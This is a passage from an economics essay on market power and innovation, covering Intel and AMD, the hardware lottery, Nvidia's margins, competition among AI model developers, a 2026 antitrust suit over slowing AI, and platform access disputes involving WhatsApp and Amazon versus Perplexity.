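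Results from other countries vary. Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation* (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among US manufacturers, and suggested that the British results may differ because British firms were closer to their rivals in technology. Griffith and Van Reenen list studies that support the inverted U in France, Switzerland, South Africa and the Netherlands, and others that question it in Sweden and Japan. They conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the relationship is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so their conclusion is not fully independent.

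The inverted-U curve is a poor guide to dominant computing firms because the British industries it was based on had average margins between roughly zero and 13%, and a dominant chip or software company may earn several times that. If the curve does extend that far, more competition would bring more innovation from such a company. The curve is therefore a reason for caution about increasing competition where margins are already thin, but it gives little support to protecting a monopoly.

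### Why Intel competed with its own past sales

Processors rarely wear out before they become obsolete. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older machine, so Intel's new chips had to compete with the chips it had already sold. Even without rivals, a chip maker soon runs out of customers unless its next chip is enough of an improvement to make people upgrade.

Goettler and Gordon built this into a model of the industry:

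1. Each quarter, customers compare the new chips with the ones they own. They buy or wait, taking into account the improvements and price cuts they expect.
2. Intel and AMD choose their prices and research budgets. A successful project makes a firm's chip 20% faster. Success is more likely with a bigger budget, and easier for a firm that is behind.
3. Goettler and Gordon set the model's parameters, such as how much customers value speed, so that it comes close to the real prices, market shares, research spending and rate of improvement.
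4. They then remove AMD and run the model again.

The table shows four of their simulations. In the third, Intel faces an exact copy of itself, and in the last, a planner chooses prices and research to maximise the total benefit to customers and firms. The last two rows give the present value of all future gains.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Two equal Intels | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
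| Chance that the best chip improves in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% | 50.1% | 86.9% |
| Research spending per quarter | $0.8 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Customers' gain | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion | $3,012 billion | $4,032 billion |
| Industry profit | $408 billion | $567 billion | $400 billion | –$267 billion |

Without AMD, Intel would spend twice as much on research as the two firms do together, because it could charge more for each upgrade. This would bring only 4% more innovation. Over ten years, that amounts to one extra improvement, which would make the best chip 20% faster than with AMD in the market.

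Under an Intel monopoly, customers lose $121 billion, or about $12 billion a year, but the industry's profit rises by $159 billion. Someone who values a dollar of profit as much as a dollar of benefit to customers would slightly prefer the monopoly. Competition from AMD looks better to someone who cares more about customers than about Intel's shareholders.

### The assumptions behind the 4%

AMD was present throughout the data, so nobody observed how Intel behaved without it. The 4% comes from the model, and several changes would reverse the result:

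- If many more customers were buying their first computer, Intel alone would innovate less than Intel and AMD together, because it could keep selling without persuading anyone to upgrade. The AI chip market of 2026 is growing much faster than the PC market was, so it may be closer to this case.
- If firms ignored the effect of today's sales on tomorrow's demand, innovation would be about 2% faster with AMD than without it.
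- If customers cared more about speed and less about price, two firms would innovate faster than one.
- If firms learned less from each other's inventions, being ahead would be worth more. With 40% of the estimated learning, two equal firms would innovate 11% faster than a monopolist.

In 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle claims that it had rewarded PC makers for using only Intel chips. In the model's simulations, customers do slightly better if Intel shuts AMD out of 40% of the market than if it shuts AMD out of none, because faster innovation outweighs the higher prices. Customers are worse off if Intel shuts AMD out of much more. The gain at 40% is small and relies on the same assumptions, so it is weak evidence in favour of exclusive deals.

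### Intel's later record

The years after 2004 offer a rough check on the model. AMD fell far behind Intel, especially between 2011 and 2016. PC sales were also declining, so most buyers already owned a computer. The model suggests that a nearly unchallenged Intel would innovate quickly in these conditions. But Intel's best mainstream desktop processors had four cores in 2007 and still had four at the start of 2017. Its next manufacturing process, planned for about 2016, reached large-scale production only in 2019.

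In March 2017 AMD released an eight-core desktop processor for $499, about half of what Intel charged for eight cores. Intel's mainstream chips had six cores by that October and eight a year later. Intel could evidently have sold more cores at that price earlier but had not needed to.

This timing fits the competition view better than Schumpeter's, but it doesn't show that competition was the cause. Intel's manufacturing problems were partly technical and helped AMD catch up, so Intel's slow progress also contributed to the competition. Progress also didn't speed up on every measure. In Coyle and Hampton's data, CPU performance per dollar grew far more slowly after 2015 than in the decade before, even though the later period includes AMD's return. The end of easy gains from smaller transistors could explain much of that slowdown.

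Goettler and Gordon also assume that Intel's managers always maximise profit. Griffith and Van Reenen quote the economist John Hicks, who said that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". If managers without a serious rival avoid difficult projects, a monopoly will innovate less than Goettler and Gordon's model predicts.

### The hardware lottery

A dominant product can also influence which ideas succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

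Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but few people took large networks seriously until about 2012. Standard processors handled instructions largely one after another, while neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. GPUs, which were designed for graphics, happened to do this well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

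Hooker's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. Processors became about 1,000 times faster between 1980 and 2010, doubling in speed every three years. If a suitable chip had run neural networks 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor, researchers in 1995 could have had the speed that ordinary processors reached in 2010. That wouldn't necessarily have brought modern AI forward by 15 years, because the large collections of images and text that networks learn from also came later.

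Now that chip makers design for neural networks, the hardware lottery may put other ideas at a disadvantage. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to recognize rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. If a new method needs only a tenth as much arithmetic as the standard one, but a GPU performs that arithmetic at 5% of its usual speed, the new method will take twice as long, and most researchers will conclude that it doesn't work.

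*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that the lottery can also speed up research by concentrating effort on what current machines do well. Researchers can also influence the machines. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which would help create a market for the hardware. This is more realistic for small changes than for a completely different approach. According to Hooker, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore prefer ideas that have already succeeded.

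### Software lock-in

A dominant firm can make the lottery harder to escape, though the lottery can happen without one. Programmers tune their code for the most widely used chips, and the code may run badly on others. Suppose a rival chip costs 30% less, but moving to it takes $5 million of programming. A company that spends $10 million a year on chips recovers the cost in 20 months. A laboratory that spends $1 million a year needs nearly 17 years, so it will stay with the dominant chip.

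Programming languages once had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, and many researchers who wanted to study them had to use lower-level ones. No company planned this, so intent is even less useful for judging whether a firm is redirecting a technology than for judging whether it is delaying one.

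### Whether industry has narrowed AI research

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) sorted AI papers into several hundred topics and measured how evenly the papers were spread across them and how different the topics were. On most of these measures, diversity rose after 2012 and then stagnated from about 2017. Companies took part in AI research about ten times as much as in other fields, and samples of 1,000 papers with company authors were less diverse than samples without company authors. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendations and GPU software, while universities did relatively more work on health, ethics and law.

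The evidence that companies caused the narrowing is weaker. When Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each published, most of the 18 estimates showed companies as narrower, but only five were more than twice their standard error. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. These universities may have followed industry, or the universities and companies may all have followed the most promising method.

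Later work finds different strengths in universities and companies. In *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) examined about 18,000 papers and 25,000 patents on language processing. They scored a document as more novel if it combined methods, tools, datasets and measures that are usually far apart in meaning. Academic work was more novel, particularly in patents. However, *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a study in which AI papers from industrial teams were more often highly cited and disruptive, and introduced more of the best-performing models.

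A possible explanation is that universities try more unusual combinations while companies have the money to develop a few ideas fully. That division of labour works only if enough people stay at universities. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhD graduates go directly into industry.

Narrowing research to fewer methods isn't necessarily a mistake. The data in Klinger and colleagues' study end in 2020, and the concentration on neural networks has since produced large gains. But nobody can observe what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money. Continuing some research on them would benefit everyone if neural networks reached a limit, but each researcher gains most by joining the leading approach.

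### The chip industry's shared roadmap

Firms can also redirect research by agreement. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials, masks and testing equipment, which come from many companies. If six suppliers each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all six will be ready on time is 26%. If a shared timetable raises each supplier's chance to 95%, the chance for all six rises to 74%.

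The US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing such a timetable in the early 1990s, and firms from Europe and Asia joined in 1998. The roadmap covered about the next 15 years, listing what each part of the process would have to achieve and by when. Targets that nobody yet knew how to meet were marked in red. Suppliers could then invest in a machine years before anyone ordered it, with some confidence that the rest of the industry would be ready to use it.

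New generations of chips arrived about every three years before the mid-1990s and about every two years for a while afterwards. The roadmap probably contributed to this speedup, although firms also raced to beat its dates, and there is no similar industry without a roadmap for comparison. The roadmap can't have created Moore's law, which had already held for more than 25 years, but it may have sustained the law by turning the forecast into a schedule for firms to follow.

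The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied a related effort, the research consortium Sematech, which 14 US chip makers and the government formed in 1987. They estimated in 1996 that membership reduced the firms' own research spending by roughly $300 million a year. This suggests that sharing results saved members from repeating one another's work.

Steady progress also discouraged other kinds of chip. At the rate in Hooker's figures, general-purpose processors doubled in speed in the three years it could take to develop a specialised chip. A design twice as fast as the processors on sale when work began would only match those on sale when it launched. Hooker argues that this made hardware companies avoid risk, which is partly why neural networks had to wait for a chip designed for games.

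### Comparing invention, price, variety and reach

The answer to whether a dominant firm or standard helps a technology depends on which of its effects one measures.

| Case | Invention | Price | Variety | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel without AMD, in Goettler and Gordon's model | 4% faster | 53% higher | One supplier instead of two | 24% fewer chips sold |
| AI research built around GPUs | Faster for neural networks, slower for methods that suit GPUs badly | Lower for the arithmetic GPUs do well | Probably fewer methods | Wide where data are plentiful, less certain elsewhere |
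| Shared chip roadmap | Probably faster | Lower per transistor | Fewer specialised designs | Wider, through cheap general-purpose chips |

The roadmap's benefits spread widely because many competing firms used it. Without AMD, Intel alone would have controlled both the improvements and the price. Customers would have waited until a new chip was about 5.1 times as fast as their old one before upgrading, compared with 3.6 times with AMD in the market. The best chip on sale would have been slightly better, but the chip in a typical computer would have been further behind it.

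## Market power in AI chips, models and access to users

Nvidia received at least 80% of spending on AI chips in late 2025. Dozens of firms supply language models, but their products often reach people through a competitor's phone, messaging service or online shop. A firm that can raise prices at one of these layers may have little power at the next, so it makes sense to judge each layer separately, using the same kinds of evidence as in the Bell cases.

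### Nvidia's prices and Google's costs

In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered far more peak performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300. The data are scaled so that Nvidia's older H100, at its 2025 price, has a value of 1.

| Chip | What Epoch AI counts as the price | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | What customers pay | 1.8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | What customers pay | 2.3 |
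| Amazon Trainium2 | What Amazon pays its manufacturing partners | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | What Google pays its manufacturing partners | 5.9 |

Only the Nvidia prices include the chip designer's profit, which is large. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 75% in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

To compare the chips on equal terms, one can either subtract Nvidia's margin from the price of the GB300 or add a similar margin to the cost of the TPU.

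| Assumed margin | GB300 at cost (TPU at cost: 5.9) | TPU with margin added (GB300 at market price: 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 9.3 | 1.5 |

If Nvidia's margin on the GB300 is 60%, the two chips are about equally good for what they cost to make. If the margin is 75%, as it is for the company as a whole, the GB300 is about 1.6 times better.

Google gets cheaper computing by avoiding Nvidia's margin. An AI laboratory choosing between Nvidia's chips and TPUs wouldn't save most of the gap, because it would pay Google's margin when renting TPUs, and Epoch AI doesn't count that margin. The cost figures probably also leave out most of what Google spends on designing its chips, whereas Nvidia has to cover its design costs from its gross profit.

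The Lerner index is a poor guide to market power in chips, so it's more useful to estimate how long the margin delays gains in performance per dollar for buyers. If Nvidia's margin fell to 50% and its costs stayed the same, its prices would halve. Performance per dollar would immediately double, a gain that takes 1.7 years at the recent trend. But buyers would get more chips for their money only if someone could make more chips.

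### Rival chips and scarce parts

Despite its low costs, Google had not won much of the market by the end of 2025. The table gives shares calculated from Epoch AI's sales data. Nvidia's true share may be slightly higher, because the data group a few of its older chips with those of other companies.

| | Mid-2024 (Q2) | Late 2025 (Q4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of spending | 80% | 80% |
| Nvidia's share of computing capacity sold | 67% | 73% |

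Nvidia's share of capacity rose because its new Blackwell chips were much better than its old ones. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 together made up only 5% of spending but 11% of capacity in late 2025.

Software written for Nvidia's chips helps Nvidia keep its customers. Until recently, many customers also couldn't buy the main alternatives, because Google and Amazon used their chips themselves or rented them out. Google and its partner Broadcom have now begun to sell Google's TPU chips directly, though Epoch AI's data don't yet include those sales. If Nvidia's margin depends mainly on a lack of alternatives, it should fall as TPU sales grow.

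The margin could also stay high because chips are scarce. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the leading chips of Nvidia and Google, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they need. Suppose factories can produce only a million AI chips this year, at a cost of $10,000 each, and a million buyers would pay at least $40,000. Even ten competing designers would charge about $40,000, since a lower price would only attract more buyers than there are chips. More competition among designers would not produce more chips that year, though it might let TSMC or the memory makers collect more of the $30,000 profit on each chip.

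In that situation, Nvidia's high prices affect who gets the chips more than how many are made. Its market power would do more harm if it used long-term orders to keep rivals from getting factory space or memory, or if high prices discouraged customers from making the commitments that fund new factories.

Sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules for China, show how much buyers will pay when their choice is restricted. Buyers spent about $18 billion on it in 2024 and 2025, although it delivered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. That comparison slightly understates the H20's usefulness, because its arithmetic was slow but its fast memory made it better at running models than its peak speed suggests. The US government, rather than Nvidia, kept better chips off the market.

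### Competition among model developers

The market for models looks much more competitive. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The brief also finds that eight developers have a model among those with the best performance for their price, compared with two developers three years earlier. A model usually stays in that group for only a few months.

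Prices followed a similar pattern. Adjusted for quality, they fell by nearly 80% over those 27 months, or by about half each year. That is slower than the five- to tenfold yearly fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score, probably because the OECD's index averages many models, while the other measure tracks the cheapest model that reaches that score.

A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. If the price falls by 80% but an agent uses 20 times as many tokens as a chatbot, each task costs four times as much. A rising AI bill may therefore have nothing to do with market power.

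Some legal scholars still expect AI to become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. They argue that training a model costs a lot while answering one more question costs little, and that the developer of a popular model collects more user data, which it can use to improve the model.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute that user data and training costs make AI a natural monopoly. They argue that user data matters much less now that developers improve models by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. They also think that training is cheap relative to the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion a year to run its models and $13 billion in revenue. On these figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model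 and split the customers would spend $7 billion between them, and the extra 17% is not enough to rule out competition.

But the $1 billion covers only the final training run, not the experiments and other training that took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If total development costs were $10 billion, one firm would spend $15 billion and two would together spend $25 billion, or 67% more. So the case against natural monopoly depends heavily on whether a second firm can avoid repeating the first one's experiments.

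Goldstein and Salib think it can. They point to "fast followers", such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, which release models about as good as the leading ones were six months earlier. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in 2024, compared with more than $100 million for the weaker GPT-4, although DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research.

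Scaling estimates for AI capability suggest that sharply diminishing returns to compute make it harder for a leader to stay far ahead. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods would score about 9 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Leading models gain about 14 points a year, so the follower would be about eight months behind.

How much the eight-month gap matters depends on the customer. Someone who wants emails summarised will hardly notice it. But the same 9-point difference means that the leader's model can complete tasks about four times as long, and a company that needs such long tasks done may have only two or three suppliers.

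### Secrecy, withheld models and capital

Fast following works only if followers can learn the leader's methods, which leading laboratories mostly keep secret. If followers stay six months behind while the leader improves twice as fast as before, the gap grows from 7 index points to 14. The leader's model could then complete tasks about nine times as long as those a follower's model can complete, rather than three times. Algorithms that work best in very large training runs would also favour the leader.

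A remedy like the 1956 Bell decree would do little about this secrecy. Bell's patents had already publicly described its inventions, so other firms only needed permission to use them. Free patent licences would not reveal a training method that a laboratory has never published.

Developers also have models that they haven't released. A developer may hold one back because it is unsafe or too expensive to run, or because it is more valuable as a research assistant that competitors can't use. The OECD is concerned about selective access, in which a developer offers its most capable model only to chosen partners. That could give large cloud, security or financial companies an advantage over smaller rivals until another developer sells an equally good model.

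Money is the most obvious obstacle to new developers. The five largest US technology companies invested about $400 billion in 2025. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had 74% of the world market in 2023, according to figures the OECD cites. All three also offer their own AI products, so a new developer may have to rent computers from a competitor.

Yet large incumbents have not always won. In 2017 Google had the money and the computers, and its researchers had just invented the Transformer. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, and Anthropic, founded later, still overtook it. Both relied on investment from large technology companies, including Google in Anthropic's case, so their success is good evidence that newcomers can raise money but weaker evidence that they can compete without incumbents' support.

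### The lawsuit over slowing down

Competitors can also delay a technology by agreeing to slow its development. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

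Most of the alleged agreement took place in public on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, but two of their leaders had already discussed the legal risk. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting.

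US antitrust law distinguishes an agreement from similar decisions that firms make independently. If each company had decided on its own that slower development was wise, there would be no violation. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the public replies amounted to a commitment, not just support for an idea. Firms may also lobby together for a law that restricts their whole industry. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

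Good intentions might not protect the companies if a court found an agreement between them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left that judgement to Congress. The best argument for an exemption is that companies that want to coordinate on safety may otherwise hold back because they fear such a ruling.

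The argument against an antitrust exemption for safety talks between companies is that it could also cover discussions of release dates and prices. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Guidance could let companies share test results, for example, but a joint limit on training would still need a law.

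Even a short delay could matter to subscribers. If every new model came out two months late, the longest tasks the best model on sale could handle would be about a third shorter, assuming time horizons double every 3.6 months. Subscribers might also gain if the delay prevented a serious accident, but the price of a subscription doesn't reflect that benefit.

Researchers could check whether progress slowed by comparing the four companies' progress after 12 September with that of developers who had not joined the exchange. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October found faster progress. But it relied partly on earlier data, and a company can delay its next model without immediately affecting its current ones.

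### Who controls access to users

A new AI product may work well and still fail to spread because another company controls access to its customers. AT&T had this kind of power over telephone equipment. The table summarises three recent cases.

| Platform | What its owner restricted | For how long | Owner's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Rivals' chances of being the default on phones and browsers | About two decades | Phone and browser makers chose the best search engine |
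| WhatsApp (Meta) | General-purpose AI assistants from other companies | Banned from January to March 2026, then charged a fee | Technical strain, and rivals should pay like other businesses |
| Amazon's online shop | Perplexity's AI shopping agent | A technical block in 2025; a court ban in March 2026 that judges suspended | Unauthorised access to customers' accounts |

Google paid Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default on their products. A US court found in 2024 that such deals had helped Google keep an illegal monopoly. In September 2025 the court banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini assistant, but let the company keep paying to be the default. No AI assistant had held a default position for long by then, so there is little evidence yet of how much a default matters for them. Assistants differ from one another more visibly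 than search engines do, which may make people more willing to switch.

Until January 2026, people could talk to several companies' AI assistants on WhatsApp, including ChatGPT and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke, as the EU's competition chief noted in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). On 15 October 2025, Meta had announced new terms that excluded these assistants from the software businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. This left only Meta's own assistant, according to *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?*, a summary of the case by the law firm Steptoe.

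Meta let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee in March, after the European Commission intervened. Teresa Ribera, the competition chief, considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while its investigation continues, until June 2029 at the latest. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that Meta planned to appeal. The company called the order "regulatory overreach" and objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it.

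Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their assistants put technical pressure on the service. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument has some force for ChatGPT, which has its own popular app, but much less for a small company that built its assistant around WhatsApp. In December 2026 the UK's competition authority opened its own investigation, according to Euronews' *UK launches investigation into Meta's AI dominance on WhatsApp* (2026).

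WhatsApp is the best of the three cases for measuring a delay. The assistants worked before the ban, the dates are clear, and Meta had a competing product. If Meta restores free access only where the Commission requires it, researchers could compare the growth of small assistants in Europe with their growth in countries where Meta still charges or excludes them. Nobody has published such a comparison yet. The Commission based its decision on a first look at the evidence and has not made a final finding that Meta broke the law.

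In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an agent that can find and buy products on Amazon.com when a user asks. Amazon had told Perplexity beforehand that it would not allow this. The main dispute was over Perplexity's decision not to include a signal telling websites that an agent was at work. Such a signal would have made the agent easy to block. Amazon blocked the agent once, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then changed the software to get around the block.

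Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under anti-hacking laws, accusing it of disguising its AI shopping agent as a human shopper. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing AI product that threatened its income from advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon had a commercial motive, because shoppers who send an agent do not look at advertisements and Amazon had launched its own AI agents that year. It could also have had genuine concerns about the safety of customers' accounts.

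A district court banned the agent from the shop in March 2026. Higher judges overturned the ban on 4 August. In the appeal court's opinion, Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, traced how the system works:

1. The user's own browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The agent sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's computers.
3. Those computers send back instructions, such as which button to press.

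The appeal court judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's system, because Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked for a new hearing, but in September the court left its ruling in place.

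The March order against Comet probably caused no delay itself, because the district court suspended it for a week from the start and the appeal court then suspended it until it decided the appeal. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), however, describes the order as having kept Comet out of customers' accounts.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit shopping agents. As Rijo points out, Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service, and it may try to detect agents and block them. A large shop could slow their spread without winning in court. The effect would depend on how many other shops did the same, since an agent that can't use Amazon is still useful elsewhere.

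### Whether AI strengthens the large firms that use it

Market power could also grow among businesses that buy AI. Large firms are more likely to use it, so it may help them pull further ahead, at least at first. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggests that this effect later reverses. In its model, firms differ in productivity and each decides whether to adopt AI. Adoption has a fixed cost, for example for training staff and reorganising work, so only firms above a certain level of productivity, which are also the larger firms, find it worthwhile.

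When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it use more of it and grow, and some smaller firms start using it. An example shows why the order matters. One large firm sells $40 million of goods, six small firms sell $10 million each, and adopting AI raises a firm's sales by 25%.

| Who uses AI | Large firm's sales | Total sales | Large firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $40 million | $100 million | 40% |
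| The large firm | $50 million | $110 million | 45% |
| The large firm and three small ones | $50 million | $117.5 million | 43% |
| Everyone | $50 million | $125 million | 40% |

In the full model, concentration (the share of sales going to the largest 10% of firms) peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The pattern is the same even if firms can improve AI with their own data, which might be expected to favour large firms throughout.

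In the model, average markups could keep rising even as industries become less concentrated. Larger firms charge higher markups because their customers are less sensitive to price. A firm of typical size charges about 16% above its marginal cost, and one that sells twice as much charges about 20% above. If AI spreads because it becomes easier to adopt, average markups rise and then fall, much as concentration does. If it spreads because AI itself gets cheaper, average markups keep rising, because large firms that use it keep part of the savings instead of passing them all on to customers.

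Firooz and colleagues chose the model's settings to match US data as closely as they could.

| Measure | US data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 18% | 15.2% |
| Share of workers employed by those firms | 32% | 33.8% |
| Jobs that require AI skills | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Pay of skilled workers relative to others | 1.65 | 1.61 |

According to the Census Bureau, AI adoption had reached 24.6% by the autumn of 2026. If the model is right, the US economy is already past the level of adoption at which concentration peaks, and further adoption should reduce it.

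That conclusion depends on what counts as adoption. In the model, an adopter changes how it produces its goods, whereas the Census Bureau counts any recent use. At most 8% of firms used AI in four or more business functions last winter. If only those firms are adopters in the model's sense, AI could still be increasing concentration. Recalibrating the model to the lower figure might also move the peak, so it isn't clear which side of the peak the economy is on.

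Firooz and colleagues also compared industries, using job advertisements to measure how much each had adopted AI. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more than in others, the top firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was only 0.1 points, with a standard error of 1.3. But markups rose with AI hiring in both periods.

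This fits the model, but the data cover publicly listed companies, so they mostly leave out the smaller firms whose arrival is supposed to reduce concentration. AI also changed between the two periods, from specialised prediction systems that needed a company's own data to chatbots that anyone can use. This change could explain the weaker link with concentration even if adoption had stayed the same.

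The model can't show what a dominant AI supplier would do, because it assumes that new suppliers can freely enter the market. Each supplier charges 1.5 times its marginal cost, and quadrupling the number of suppliers halves the price of AI to its users. But if a dominant supplier kept AI expensive, fewer small firms would probably adopt it, and large firms would keep their advantage for longer. Market power in chips or models could therefore increase concentration in industries unrelated to computing.

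### What governments should do

People who favour early intervention worry that market power will be harder to undo later. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whose work Goldstein and Salib criticise, have proposed regulating AI companies' prices and products as if they were utilities, funding competitors, or creating a publicly owned alternative. The Brookings essay on open intelligence also argues that concentrated control slows AI's spread. The evidence on access to users supports concern about concentration better than the evidence on models, where prices have fallen and leaders have changed often.

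Goldstein and Salib recommend doing "nothing, at least for now" about market power in AI models. They argue that temporary profits at the frontier reward developers for taking risks, while fast followers soon compete those profits away. They particularly oppose utility regulation, because officials would have to decide what a good model is when experts disagree about how to build the next one.

They support their argument with the inverted-U theory of competition and innovation, which is a poor guide to firms with margins as high as Nvidia's. But they deliberately exclude chips, cloud computing and companies that operate at several layers from their analysis, and they accept that a chip supplier could end up with much of the profit from AI. Their advice also assumes that followers will keep getting chips and reaching customers, the two things other firms have the most power to prevent.

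Firooz and colleagues instead use their model to recommend a subsidy of about 3% on the revenue of firms that use AI. They reason that firms with market power produce too little and that AI would help them produce more. The estimated benefit is small, equal to a 0.35% rise in consumption, and the model leaves out the cost of the transition. The subsidy would also go mainly to large firms at first, and a chip or AI model supplier with enough market power could take part of it by raising its prices.

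The OECD recommends watching the market closely, helping new firms get data and computing power, and making it easier for customers to switch between AI products. It also wants regulators to examine partnerships and acquisitions that could shut out rivals. It warns that intervening too early may discourage innovation, but waiting too long may leave a few firms in control.

In the WhatsApp case, the Commission used an emergency procedure because its ordinary investigations take years, but its order still came almost eight months after Meta announced the ban. At the recent rate, AI time horizons more than quadruple in that time.
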